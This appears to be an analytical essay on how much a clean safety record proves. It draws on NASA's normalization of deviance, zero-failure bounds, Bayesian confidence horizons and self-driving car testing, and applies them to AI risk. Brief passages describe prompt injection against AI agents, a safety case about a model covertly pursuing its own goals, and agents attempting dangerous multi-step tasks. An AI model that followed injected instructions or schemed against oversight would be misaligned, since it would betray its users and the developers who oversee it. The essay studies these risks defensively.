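Specialists disagree about how strong the general tendency is. A writer for AIHA, a workplace health and safety association, says the research is "unequivocal" that people more often find near-misses reassuring than alarming. Dillon, who did much of that research, is more cautious in *Close encounters*. She cites a 1998 study of two hurricanes that threatened South Carolina in 1996. The first missed the state, but the researchers found no sign that this false alarm affected evacuation for the second.

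Managers can also help staff recognize near-misses. Design World describes a study of anomalies on NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. Staff were more likely to recognize a near-miss when their managers stressed safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they emphasized the project's significance.

### Learning and then forgetting

Experiments last about an hour, but a quiet period can last for decades. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied learning over a longer period in organizations that launch rockets into orbit. They found that these organizations learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and that knowledge gained from failure faded more slowly. If so, an organization with a long run of successes depends on what it learned from its old failures.

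The statistics are open to serious doubt. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* applied the standard method for such studies to artificial data in which nobody learns anything, and the results still showed strong evidence of learning. A simple example shows how. If many companies each launch two rockets, and a coin toss decides whether each launch succeeds, about half of the companies will have one success and one failure. Among these, every company that failed first succeeded second, and vice versa. Comparing each company with its own average would therefore suggest that failure improves later performance and success worsens it.

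This bias would push results in the direction Madsen and Desai found, though it is unclear how much it affects their study. When the researchers applied improved methods to liver transplants, they found no direct evidence of learning from failure.

In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler used two NASA accidents to develop a theory that organizations' attention swings between safety and other goals, then tested it on drug companies. UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that 48 of the 146 companies had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004, such as having to withdraw a drug for safety reasons or add a new boxed warning to its label. After an error, a company applied for significantly fewer patents, did more drug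 testing and published more articles connected to new clinical trials, but this caution declined over time.

Patents and trials are only proxies for what managers care about. A company that runs extra trials to answer a specific question about a drug might stop because it has the answer, rather than because it is forgetting. Haunschild and colleagues think companies do forget, because in their account the other activities that take over lead to later errors. Polidoro told Becker's Hospital Review, in *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?*, that early success in preventing a repeat gives companies a false sense of security.

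Their result is compatible with Madsen and Desai's, because a company that improves a design after a failure can keep the better design long after its managers have stopped worrying about another failure.

Vaughan doubts that forgetting explains much of what happened at NASA. After *Challenger*, the agency hired more safety staff, then let many of them go when its budget was cut. The White House and Congress imposed the cuts, and in Vaughan's account they would have done so even if NASA had remembered the accident clearly. The run of successful missions still mattered, because it revived the belief that the shuttle was a routine vehicle and so made the cuts seem reasonable.

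### AI agents that worked last time

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in December 2025, in Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. His main concern is AI agents, systems that can act on a user's behalf, for example by sending email or running code. In an attack called *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads, and the agent may follow them.

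Rehberger argues that companies let agents take consequential actions even though the underlying models do not reliably follow instructions. This usually goes well, so companies become less careful or drop human oversight altogether because "it worked last time". In his view, they mistake the absence of a successful attack for robust security. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, shares the worry and asks whether anyone will care before an attack does enough economic harm to make headlines.

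A clean record is even weaker evidence for AI agents than it was for the O-rings. Every launch exposed the joint to hot gas and high pressure, but an agent that has read 10,000 harmless emails has had no exposure to prompt injection. Its users see a long record of success, but only attempted attacks show whether it can resist them. Attackers may also wait until agents control something worth stealing, in which case the record would stay clean until the stakes were high. Rehberger's essay is a warning, though, and doesn't measure how much oversight companies have dropped.

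Barkett and colleagues argue more broadly that each generation of the most capable AI models released without a catastrophe raises the implicit baseline of acceptable risk for the next. This makes it harder to argue for stricter standards just as the models become more capable. NASA had a specification that allowed no O-ring erosion, and an outsider could have held the agency to it. AI developers have no mature standard of that kind, so the industry's previous practice tends to become the standard.

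The UK AI Security Institute's decision to allow open internet access during tests fits this description well, because its staff had accepted the practice for weaker models and were slow to reconsider it for stronger ones.

Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of drift: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, organizational structures that keep warnings from the people who could act on them, and weakening independent oversight. They illustrate these with *Challenger*, Three Mile Island, and the Boeing 737 MAX. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had a partial meltdown in 1979, had for years handled small faults with informal workarounds. Boeing engineers gradually gave a minor piece of flight software on the 737 MAX more control over the aircraft, and each change was judged acceptable. The software later contributed to two crashes. Boeing employees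 had done much of the safety certification on the government's behalf.

### How often drift ends badly

All three of these organizations ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and acknowledge that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

Imagine 1,000 companies that work with dangerous technology. Ten of them have a disaster, and investigators find that nine of those ten had drifted. If 900 of the 1,000 had drifted, nine out of ten is exactly what we would expect if drift made no difference. If only 300 had drifted, then 3% of the drifters had a disaster, against one in 700 of the others, and drift made a disaster about 21 times as likely. Investigators can't tell these situations apart without looking at the 990 companies that had no disaster, and public inquiries don't examine those companies.

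Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry it covered, from oil and gas to healthcare. They take this as a sign that the problem is general, and it probably is. But if this drift is everywhere and disasters are rare, then finding it at an AI company is weak evidence that the company is heading for a disaster.

The shuttle program had anomalies on every mission. NASA accepted many of them, and two of those problems each destroyed a shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the *Challenger* commission, compared flying with known problems to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that the comparison is possible only in hindsight, because a person playing Russian roulette knows the gun may be loaded. Vaughan adds that researchers know less about organizations that began to decline and then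 recovered.

Drift still matters because a company should want to avoid even a small increase in the chance of a catastrophe. The cases give AI developers good reason to look for drift in their own work, but they don't justify a confident prediction that it will end in disaster.

### Telling drift from learning

Some relaxation after success is desirable. A crew on the first flight of a new aircraft should be more nervous than a crew on the thousandth. The doctors who dropped some monitoring once their techniques had become safer were presumably right, but an observer who saw only the reduced monitoring might have accused them of normalizing deviance. Barkett and colleagues concede that the signs of drift they see at AI companies, including how the companies have revised their safety policies, are also consistent with learning.

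One way to tell the difference is to ask whether people know why things have gone well. The Board found that NASA's engineers knew what was happening to the O-rings and the foam but never understood why. They could say how deep the last erosion was but had no good basis for predicting how deep the next would be on a colder day.

Inspecting a shuttle's O-rings after landing should be able to raise the risk estimate as well as lower it. NASA took clean rings as a sign that the last fix had worked, and burned rings as a sign that the joint could take the damage. If both results are reassuring, the inspection adds no evidence of safety. Hanson attributes the opposite mistake to people who tighten rules after accidents and never loosen them. The remedy is to write down, before a flight or the release of an AI model, which findings would raise the risk estimate.

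Barkett and colleagues propose using the timing of policy revisions to test whether companies are learning or drifting. Revisions should follow new safety information if companies are learning, and competitive events such as a rival's release if they are drifting. Drift should also make the language more permissive. This is a good test, and someone could try it now with the public revision histories. But a rival's release can itself be safety information, because it shows what models can do. Barkett and colleagues also expect a company that is learning to qualify or strengthen its thresholds, which leaves too little room for it to learn that a rule was stricter than necessary.

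OpenAI's pauses and new safeguards in 2026 would pass the timing test, since they followed incidents and new test results. But NASA also tightened its practices after *Challenger*, and this is easier to do right after an incident than to sustain a few years into a quiet period, when vigilance can weaken without any change to the written policy. A company could prepare for that period by recording what share of strange model behaviors its staff investigate, how long they spend on each one, and how often a review delays a release. If those numbers fall and no finding explains why, the company is probably becoming less vigilant.

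## How long a clean record must be to support a given limit

A company may look hard for the kind of event its risk limit guards against and find none for several years. Whether this record supports the limit depends on how long it is and on what else the company knows about the system. The record alone is much weaker evidence than most people would guess.

### The zero-failure bound

Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe in a year. Assume that it is the same every year and that one year's luck has no effect on the next. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* years in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were high, a long clean record would be a remarkable stroke of luck. Statisticians commonly rule out any *p* that would have given the observed record less than a 5% chance. The highest *p* they can't rule out solves

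(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The solution, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), is the *zero-failure bound* at 95% confidence. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. This approximation is too high for very short records but works well for records of about 30 years or more.

| Clean years | Highest yearly chance not excluded at 95% confidence |
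|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or one in 10,000 |

Supporting a limit of one in 10,000 a year therefore takes about 30,000 clean years. Even at only 50% confidence, it takes about 6,900 years.

Counting tasks instead of years doesn't help either. If a system does a million tasks a year, it meets the yearly limit only if the chance of catastrophe per task is below one in 10 billion. Showing that would take 30 billion clean tasks, which is again 30,000 years' worth. Pooling records across companies helps if the limit applies to each company separately. Ten similar companies with ten clean years each have 100 company-years among them, which lowers the bound for each company to 3% a year. Pooling doesn't help if the limit applies to the whole industry, because the combined bound for the ten companies is 26% a year, the same as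 the bound from ten clean years of the industry as a whole.

The bound is much more useful for events that a developer can test for thousands of times. In *R-BED*, a procedure Srivastava (2026) proposes for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, 29 clean trials bound the failure rate below 10%, 299 below 1%, and 2,995 below 0.1%. The trials have to be independent and resemble real use. Srivastava also wants evaluators to fix the highest tolerable rate before they test. If the bound is above that rate, the safety claim stays "unresolved", even if no trial failed.

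### Why "not excluded" does not mean "likely"

Four clean years are too few to rule out a 53% yearly chance of catastrophe, but they don't show that the chance is near 53%. The record fits a 1% yearly chance much better, because a system with that level of risk would go four years without a catastrophe 96% of the time, whereas a system with a 53% yearly chance would do so only 5% of the time.

A healthy 30-year-old has gone 30 years without dying. Based on that record alone, the upper bound on their chance of dying in the coming year is 9.5%. The true figure is closer to one in 1,000, which we know from the records of millions of other people.

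*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that "confidence" has two "radically different meanings". In the zero-failure bound, 95% confidence means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. To calculate that probability, an assessor needs some opinion about the system from before the record began.

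A critic who says that the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe "could still be 53%" after four years without one is right that the record doesn't rule this out, but has given no reason to believe the risk is that high. A company that cites the same four years as proof of a tiny risk is in a worse position, because so short a record can't prove that.

### An old problem

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before anyone proposed risk limits for AI. US and European rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operating life of an aircraft type. Regulators translate this into a chance of at most one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹, per flight hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, a number like this comes from an overall goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all of the aircraft's systems. A large aircraft has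 roughly 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate.

By the zero-failure bound, a manufacturer would need three billion clean flight hours to show that a single failure condition occurs less than once per billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to log that many.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, made this case about software. Engineers can often calculate how fast a metal part wears out, but software fails because of design mistakes that nobody has noticed. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, summarizes the argument that the limited flying before certification "added almost nothing" to what the manufacturer could already claim. Littlewood and Strigini also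 thought that manufacturers' other evidence did not make the claims plausible. They called such requirements *ultra-high*, meaning that a system could fall short of them and still pass any test its makers could feasibly run.

Regulators have mostly avoided the problem by relying on other evidence or requiring less of each system. According to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022), Western aviation regulators ask manufacturers to show that they followed high-quality practices, rather than for statistical evidence about design faults. Britain's nuclear regulator also wants statistical testing, but usually for systems that are one of several layers of protection, so no single system needs ultra-high reliability. Aviation accident rates have still fallen for decades. A safety claim can be true before it is proven, but passengers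 on the early flights had to trust that it was.

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. US drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as that average. A fleet of 100 cars that each drove 100,000 miles a year would need more than 27 years to cover that distance. Average human drivers would cover ten million miles without a death about nine times out of ten, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that a self-driving car is as safe as they are.

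Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, was disappointed that the RAND paper did not mention its predecessors in aerospace from almost 25 years earlier. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, notes that the rate for human drivers is hard to determine, so companies are tempted to choose a flattering one. A company might compare its own driving in easy conditions with a human average that includes dangerous ones. Koopman also objects to the RAND calculation because both the cars and the roads keep changing. Strigini agrees that the assumption of an unchanging car is normally wrong, but defends the calculation because it shows whether a claim would hold up even under the best possible conditions. If 10 million miles are too few to support a claim about an unchanging car, they are also too few when the car keeps changing.

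### What other evidence can add

A company usually knows more about its system than how long it has run without a disaster. It may have tested the parts separately, run simulations, or built a simple backup that engineers can check line by line. Bayesian inference combines such knowledge with the record. The drilling regulator who weighed two possible levels of danger used a simple version of this method.

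A real assessor has to say how probable every possible failure rate was before the record began. Hardly anyone can do this honestly, so people tend to pick a mathematically convenient curve instead. Zhao and colleagues warn that this adds unjustified assumptions. When the data contain few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on those assumptions.

Their alternative is *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only what she can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is no higher than the engineers' target." The result is the most pessimistic answer given by any curve that fits this statement.

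Suppose the company wants to claim that its car is at least as safe as an average driver, and its engineers were aiming for a car 100 times safer. The assessor is 90% sure that they succeeded. She hasn't said how dangerous the car might be if they failed, so the method assigns the remaining 10% to the death rate that makes the claim hardest to support, which is one just above the average driver's. A car with that rate could easily drive tens of millions of miles without a death, whereas a much more dangerous car would soon cause one.

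The assessor now has only two cars to compare. Her odds start at 9 to 1 in favor of the safe one, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so a clean record must be about 2.1 times (19/9) as probable with the safe car as with the other. This *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly the record favors safety. Over 69 million miles, the safe car would have a clean record with about 99% probability and the other with about 47%, which gives the required ratio. She therefore needs 69 million clean miles, a quarter of the RAND figure.

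They are enough only for someone who was 90% sure, before the car had driven on a public road, that it was 100 times safer than a human driver. An assessor who was only 10% sure starts at odds of 1 to 9, so she needs a likelihood ratio of 171, which takes 476 million miles, well above the RAND figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong confidence might come from a simple safety system that can stop the car and doesn't depend on machine learning. But no amount of clean driving would let even the confident assessor claim that the car is better than the engineers' goal, because she gave no opinion about how far below the goal the rate might be.

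### The confidence horizon

A regulator deciding about next year needs to know the chance of getting through that year without a failure, not the failure rate for all time. Bishop and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to answer this narrower question.

Their simplest model starts from the probability *P* that the system has no dangerous design fault. A system without such a fault will never cause a mishap of the relevant kind, but a system with one eventually will. The assessor doesn't have to say how soon, because the method uses the worst case.

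Suppose 1,000 systems run for a year, of which 820 have no fault and 180 do. Severe faults would make nearly all of the faulty systems fail in that year, so the ones still running would be safe. If the faults were very mild, nearly all of the faulty systems would survive the year, but they would probably survive the next one too. The risk of a mishap in the second year, after a clean first year, is highest when a faulty system has a 47.5% chance of surviving each year. About 86 of the 180 then get through the first year, and about 41 get through the second. At the start of the second year, 906 systems have a clean record, and 45 of them, or 5%, will have a mishap before it ends.

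So an assessor who begins 82% sure that the system is free of faults can be 95% confident, after one clean year, of getting through another. In symbols, let *x* be the chance that a faulty system survives the past period, and suppose the future period is *k* times as long. The chance of no mishap in that future period is

(*P* + (1 − *P*) × *x*^(*k* + 1)) / (*P* + (1 − *P*) × *x*)

and the conservative answer is the lowest value this takes for any *x* between 0 and 1.

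The *confidence horizon* is how much future operation a mishap-free record can support at the required confidence. In this model it is always a fixed multiple *k* of the past operation. Bishop and colleagues say that their method "does not create evidence out of thin air", and a longer horizon requires a higher starting probability. For 95% confidence, a horizon equal to the past (*k* = 1) needs a starting probability of 0.82, as in the example. A horizon five times the past needs 0.92, and one 100 times the past needs 0.95. In that last case, the assessor must start with almost the confidence she wants to end up with, so she gains almost nothing from the record.

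For catastrophes, 95% isn't nearly enough, because a limit of one in 10,000 a year amounts to 99.99% confidence of getting through the next year. For a system with ten clean years, the worst case is a fault with a one-in-11 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. A system with that fault would have a 39% chance of getting through ten years and then a 9% chance of catastrophe in the eleventh. Multiplying the two gives 3.5%, so next year's risk is at most about 3.5% of the assessor's initial doubt. Ten clean years therefore support the limit only if that doubt was below 0.29%, meaning she was 99.7% sure from the beginning that the system could not cause a catastrophe. With four clean years she would need to have been 99.9% sure, and with 100 clean years about 97%.

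This is a great improvement on 30,000 years, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the initial confidence, which may be misplaced. Bishop and colleagues mention two expensive, carefully checked systems that entered service with serious faults. Early Space Shuttle software had a one-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. The first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

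It is also plausible only for simple machines, such as an automated factory crane with a basic emergency stop, to have no dangerous faults. For complex systems, the assessor can instead state her confidence that the failure rate is below some very small number. This works over periods short enough that such a rate hardly matters. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a company that is 80% sure its car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometers and wants 90% confidence of no accidents during testing. That gives *k* = 3. After one clean month with one car, the company may run three cars for the next month and nine for the month after. It has then completed 13 car-months and can run the nine cars for a little over four more months.

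### When use keeps growing

The horizon is an amount of operation, so the faster a company operates, the sooner it runs out. Bishop and colleagues consider a fleet of five vehicles that has run for two years without a mishap. With *k* = 5, its record of 120 vehicle-months supports another 600, which would last the same five vehicles ten years. If the company adds ten vehicles a month, the 600 vehicle-months last only about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the horizon from falling below about 15 months.

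If a fleet grows by the same number of vehicles every month from the start, its total operation to date grows with the square of time. The horizon in calendar time still lengthens with the record, and equals √(*k* + 1) − 1 times the record's length. For *k* = 5 the multiple is 1.45, so a year without mishaps supports about another year and a half.

Exponential growth is worse. If use grows at rate *g*, the total operation so far is proportional to e^(*gt*). The horizon *h* ends when that total has grown by a factor of *k* + 1, so e^(*gh*) = *k* + 1, and

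*h* = ln(*k* + 1) / *g*

The formula no longer includes the length of the record. If use doubles every year, *g* is about 0.69, and for *k* = 5 the horizon is about 2.6 years. It is still about 2.6 years after a decade without an incident, because the next 2.6 years will contain five times as much use as all the years before them. The table compares the three kinds of growth after four clean years.

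| *k* | Initial probability of no fault needed for 95% confidence | Horizon, constant use | Horizon, steady additions | Horizon, use doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.8 years | 0.4 years | 0.3 years |
| 1 | 0.82 | 4 years | 1.7 years | 1 year |
| 5 | 0.92 | 20 years | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 | 0.93 | 40 years | 9.3 years | 3.5 years |
| 100 | 0.95 | 400 years | 36 years | 6.7 years |

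A regulator who hears that a fast-growing technology has been safe for ten years should ask how much of its total use took place in the last two. If use doubled every year, about three quarters of it did.

### Koopman's objection

Bishop and colleagues supply the mathematics for bootstrapping, which self-driving car companies already practice. The companies start with a few vehicles and add more if nothing goes wrong. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specializes in autonomous vehicle safety, argues in *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) that companies shouldn't rely on this practice because it exposes other road users to undue risk. The criticism covers both plain mileage counting and "probably perfect" arguments, which start from a high probability that the system has no faults. Koopman sees the same problem in releasing a software update to a few cars first. *Test-centric safety assurance*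 (2022), a talk available as slides, concludes that testing without a driver in the car is unsafe and that bootstrapping won't fix this.

The example of the 1,000 systems shows why this objection is serious. The calculation gave 95% confidence about the second year, but by then 94 of the 1,000 systems had already had a mishap. A clean record can't justify the first year of operation because no record exists yet, and if the initial confidence was too high, the public finds out through accidents.

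Koopman prefers to bootstrap on the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Bishop and colleagues describe related work by Koopman in which developers keep checking that argument against what happens in operation, including near-misses and other early signs of trouble. For example, if the argument assumes that the car's sensors miss a pedestrian at most once in a million encounters, and they miss two in the first thousand, the company should stop expanding, even if neither pedestrian was hit.

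The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bishop and colleagues accept that nobody should begin even small-scale operation without good reason to think the system safe, and for cars on public roads they recommend their method only for the early period. And whatever the safety case contains, somebody has to drive the first mile without a record to rely on. But bootstrapping limits early risk by keeping early exposure small, which suits cars better than systems that could cause a catastrophe, because one bad test car can kill a few people. If a single run of an AI system could cause a catastrophe, starting with a few runs would reduce the chance of a catastrophe but not its size.

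### The same clean test, two very different conclusions

AI developers don't have to wait years, because they can test for dangerous abilities directly. They still have to work out how much future use a clean test record covers.

In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether AI models could complete dangerous multi-step tasks. Models almost never finish such tasks from the beginning, so the researchers divided each task into milestones and started the model from a prepared position before each one. On one task, a model failed all 40 attempts, ten at each of four milestones. The researchers estimated from this that its chance of completing the whole task in a single try was below one in 2,700.

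An agent in the real world may get more than one try. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate how many attempts an agent can have if the same 40 failures are to show, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the task is below 1%. They count each attempt at a milestone separately. The agent can have 169 attempts if every failure sends it back to the beginning, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof, but only ten if it keeps every milestone it has passed.

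After forty failures, the success rate at each milestone could still be about 8.8%. At that rate, an agent that has to start over after each failure needs four successes in a row, which has a chance of 0.088⁴, or about one in 16,600. Such a run could begin at 166 places in 169 attempts, so the total chance is just under 1%. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total. Its chance is about 0.8% with ten attempts and passes 1% with 11. Going from five attempts to ten makes the agent that starts over a little over three times as likely to finish the task, and the agent that keeps its progress nearly 30 times as likely.

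The design of the system affects how many attempts a clean test can justify. An agent trying to set up its own servers might lose all its progress when a session ends, or it might keep the accounts it has already opened. A developer who wipes the agent's working environment after each failed attempt can justify many more attempts from the same test results, provided the wipe works.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the agent will do no better in real use than it did from the prepared positions, which the test doesn't check. The method also assumes that the agent has no other route to its goal and that the attempts don't share a hidden cause. If one missing piece of knowledge explains all 40 failures, an agent that acquires it might pass every milestone at once. The models in the original test are long out of date, so the numbers illustrate the method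 but shouldn't be applied to current agents.

### Failures nobody has seen yet

All of these calculations concern an event that somebody has already thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) is about how likely the next session with an AI system is to produce a kind of failure that hasn't appeared before.

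Biologists have long faced a similar question about undiscovered species. A classic method estimates the chance that the next animal they see belongs to a new species by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the total number of sightings. If 1,000 sightings include 30 such species, the chance is about 3%. When most known species have been seen only once, many more probably remain undiscovered.

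Li and colleagues turn this idea into a test that developers can check as often as they like. Ordinary bounds don't allow for this, even with clean records. Suppose a company restarts its count after every incident and announces a failure rate below 1% whenever it reaches 299 clean trials in a row. Even if the true rate is 2%, the company will eventually make that announcement, after about 21,000 trials on average. The new bound holds at all times simultaneously, so a developer can stop testing as soon as the result looks good without invalidating the guarantee.

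One test of the method used about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which an AI judge had found 538 kinds of failure. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. Only 29 trials are needed to show that the chance of any failure is below 10% if all of them are clean, but real coding sessions do contain failures, and the developer has to work through a long list of them before new kinds become rare.

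A 10% chance of a new kind of failure may be acceptable when the failure is a badly written file. The method can also count only catastrophic failures, but the developer will normally have seen none. Supporting a limit of one in N then again takes roughly 3N trials without a catastrophe, or about 30,000 sessions for a limit of one in 10,000 per session.

The guarantee also requires that the chance of a new failure only go down as testers discover more kinds. This is true if the system stays the same and the tasks come from a known mix. Li and colleagues allow the mix to differ between testing and use, as long as the developer knows how. They say the problem would be "hopeless" if the failure rate could change arbitrarily from one session to the next, because past sessions would provide no information about future ones.

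## Why a clean record says less about AI than about older technologies

An airline can learn from a flight ten years ago because it still flies much the same aircraft in much the same way, but AI developers rarely have such comparable experience to draw on. If a safe AI system were certain to keep a clean record over some period, and a dangerous one had a 10% chance of doing so, the likelihood ratio would be 10. A clean record would then raise someone's confidence that the system is safe from 50% to 91%. That ratio is generous, because if the dangerous system had a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, reaching it would take about 230 clean years. Several features of AI push the ratio toward 1, where a clean record is no evidence at all.

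### Models change every few months

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, accepts past use as evidence only if it involved an identical system under identical conditions. Under this rule, a developer that replaced its model would have to start its record again. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, suggest that this may be too "Draconian". Small changes seldom make a system much less reliable, so the old record is still relevant, but working out how relevant is hard.

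Suppose there is a 90% chance that the old and new models are either both safe or both dangerous, and that each is initially as likely to be safe as dangerous. The old model's record, which has a likelihood ratio of 10 for the old model, then has a ratio of about 4.8 for the new one. Even an endless clean record for the old model would give a ratio of only 9 for the new one, because it would not reduce the 10% chance that the two models differ.

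Bishop and colleagues point out that a developer who can show convincingly that a change did not reduce safety may count the old version's record as the new version's. If the developer is only fairly sure, the old record can raise confidence in the new version only up to a limit. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) derive this limit using conservative Bayesian inference in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*. Their method requires the assessor to be, for example, 90% sure that the new version's failure rate is no higher than the old version's, whatever the old rate is. Even an endless clean record for the old version would then raise her guaranteed confidence in an untested new version to only 90%.

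To go higher she needs clean runs of the new version. After *n* of them, her confidence is

*φ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / (*φ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *φ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ)

where *φ* is her confidence that the new version is no worse, *p* is the highest failure rate she will accept, and *ε* is the lower rate the engineers were aiming for. If *p* is one in 1,000 runs and *ε* is one in 10,000, about 830 clean runs take her from 90% to 95%. An assessor with no old record who began 80% sure would need about 1,730, so a perfect old record saves about half of the testing.

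Real records from an old setting are finite, and they replace less new testing than an unlimited record would. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving car that moves to a setting with fewer difficult situations and completes 200 clean runs there. Adding 1,000 clean runs from the old setting raises confidence only from 84% to about 90%, where it levels off.

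In the clearest case for this kind of credit that Salako and colleagues describe, engineers keep the old system and add an independent monitor that can stop it. The combination can fail only where the old system would have failed, unless the monitor itself does harm, which is rare. A developer can make the same argument after adding a monitor to an unchanged AI model, but not after releasing a more capable model, which can do new things and therefore fail in new ways.

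The developer might say instead that its newer models have usually turned out safer than its older ones, but that claim is about its models in general and supports much less. Suppose one chess teacher's students beat another's 90% of the time. If you learn that the second teacher's student in today's game is a grandmaster, you should be less confident that the first teacher's student will win. Similarly, a very long clean record suggests that the old system was exceptionally safe, and a cautious assessor has to allow that such systems may be the ones with dangerous replacements. In one of Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues' examples, the old system's clean runs raise confidence in the new one up to about 500 million runs, and further clean runs lower it.

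Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to machine-learning systems may just make the failure rate rise and fall without any clear trend. A model's safety can also change while the model stays the same. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists changes in tools, tasks and human behavior among those that can alter the risk.

AI developers also deliberately make some of the changes that render old evidence obsolete. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. The argument relies on the model lacking certain abilities, such as awareness of its own situation. But that awareness makes a product more useful, so the developer will be working to increase it. The reviewers want developers to state how long such arguments are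 valid and what observed behavior would invalidate them.

Testing each new model can make up for much of the evidence lost when the old one is replaced, especially if developers also repeat the tests that the old model passed. They still have to add up the risk across models. *Who Improves the Robot* (2026), which discusses robots that help to improve later versions of themselves, notes that a bound on the risk from one round of improvement is not a lifetime guarantee. A company that replaces its model every three months, and holds each one to a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, could run a total risk of up to 0.4% over ten years.

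The old models' record carries over fairly well to a new model for harms they could already have caused. But if a harm takes an ability that only the new model has, the old models would not have caused it whether or not the new model is dangerous. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so even a long record is no evidence about the new model's risk of causing that harm.

### The safeguards were on the whole time

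Developers built up their records with safeguards in place. Suppose the safeguards stop four out of five of the catastrophes that a dangerous system would otherwise cause. The dangerous system in the first example had a 10% chance of a clean record without safeguards, but it has a 63% chance with them, and the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 1.6. If the safeguards stop 99 out of 100, the ratio is 1.02. In general, a ratio of *L* becomes *L* to the power of *f*, where *f* is the fraction of catastrophes that get past the safeguards.

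This reduction applies only to conclusions about what would happen without the safeguards. The objection is therefore close to decisive against dropping a good safeguard because nothing has happened. It doesn't apply to a company that wants to keep running the same system with the same safeguards, which can use the whole record.

It also applies to every regulated technology, and AI developers are better placed than most to deal with it. Turning off a reactor's emergency cooling as a test would be too dangerous, but a developer can run a model without its filters on an isolated computer. The isolation has to work, as the incidents of 2026 showed.

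Developers can also measure what a safeguard does while it is on. Suppose a company plants 50 examples of dangerous behavior in its logs and its monitoring system catches 40, or 80%. If the system also stopped eight real cases that year, there were probably about ten, and two got through. Without the monitoring, all ten would have. If the system found no real cases in a million sessions, that would be good evidence about the model itself, because the zero-failure bound on dangerous behavior would be about one in 270,000 sessions. These estimates depend on the planted examples resembling real cases. Monitoring also deters some people from trying to misuse a model, so the estimates may still understate how much dangerous behavior would occur without it.

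### Incidents that nobody sees or reports

The same formula applies when some incidents go unreported, with *f* as the fraction that are recorded. A likelihood ratio of 10 falls to 3.2 if half of incidents are recorded, and to 1.3 if only a tenth are.

A catastrophe that killed thousands of people would be hard to miss, although investigators might not trace it to an AI system. Precursors are much easier to miss, as OpenAI's late disclosures in September showed. Bishop and colleagues say that safety engineers would typically like to count every event that could have caused an accident, but may have only the serious accidents that people report. Those reports omit the precursors, which provide most of the useful evidence.

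Missing reports can even make a clean record a bad sign. For example, a careful company that averages three minor incidents a year and records all of them has about a 5% chance of a year with no recorded incidents. A careless company that averages ten incidents a year but records only one in ten has about a 37% chance. If an outsider knows only that one of the two had a clean year, that company is about seven times as likely to be the careless one as the careful one.

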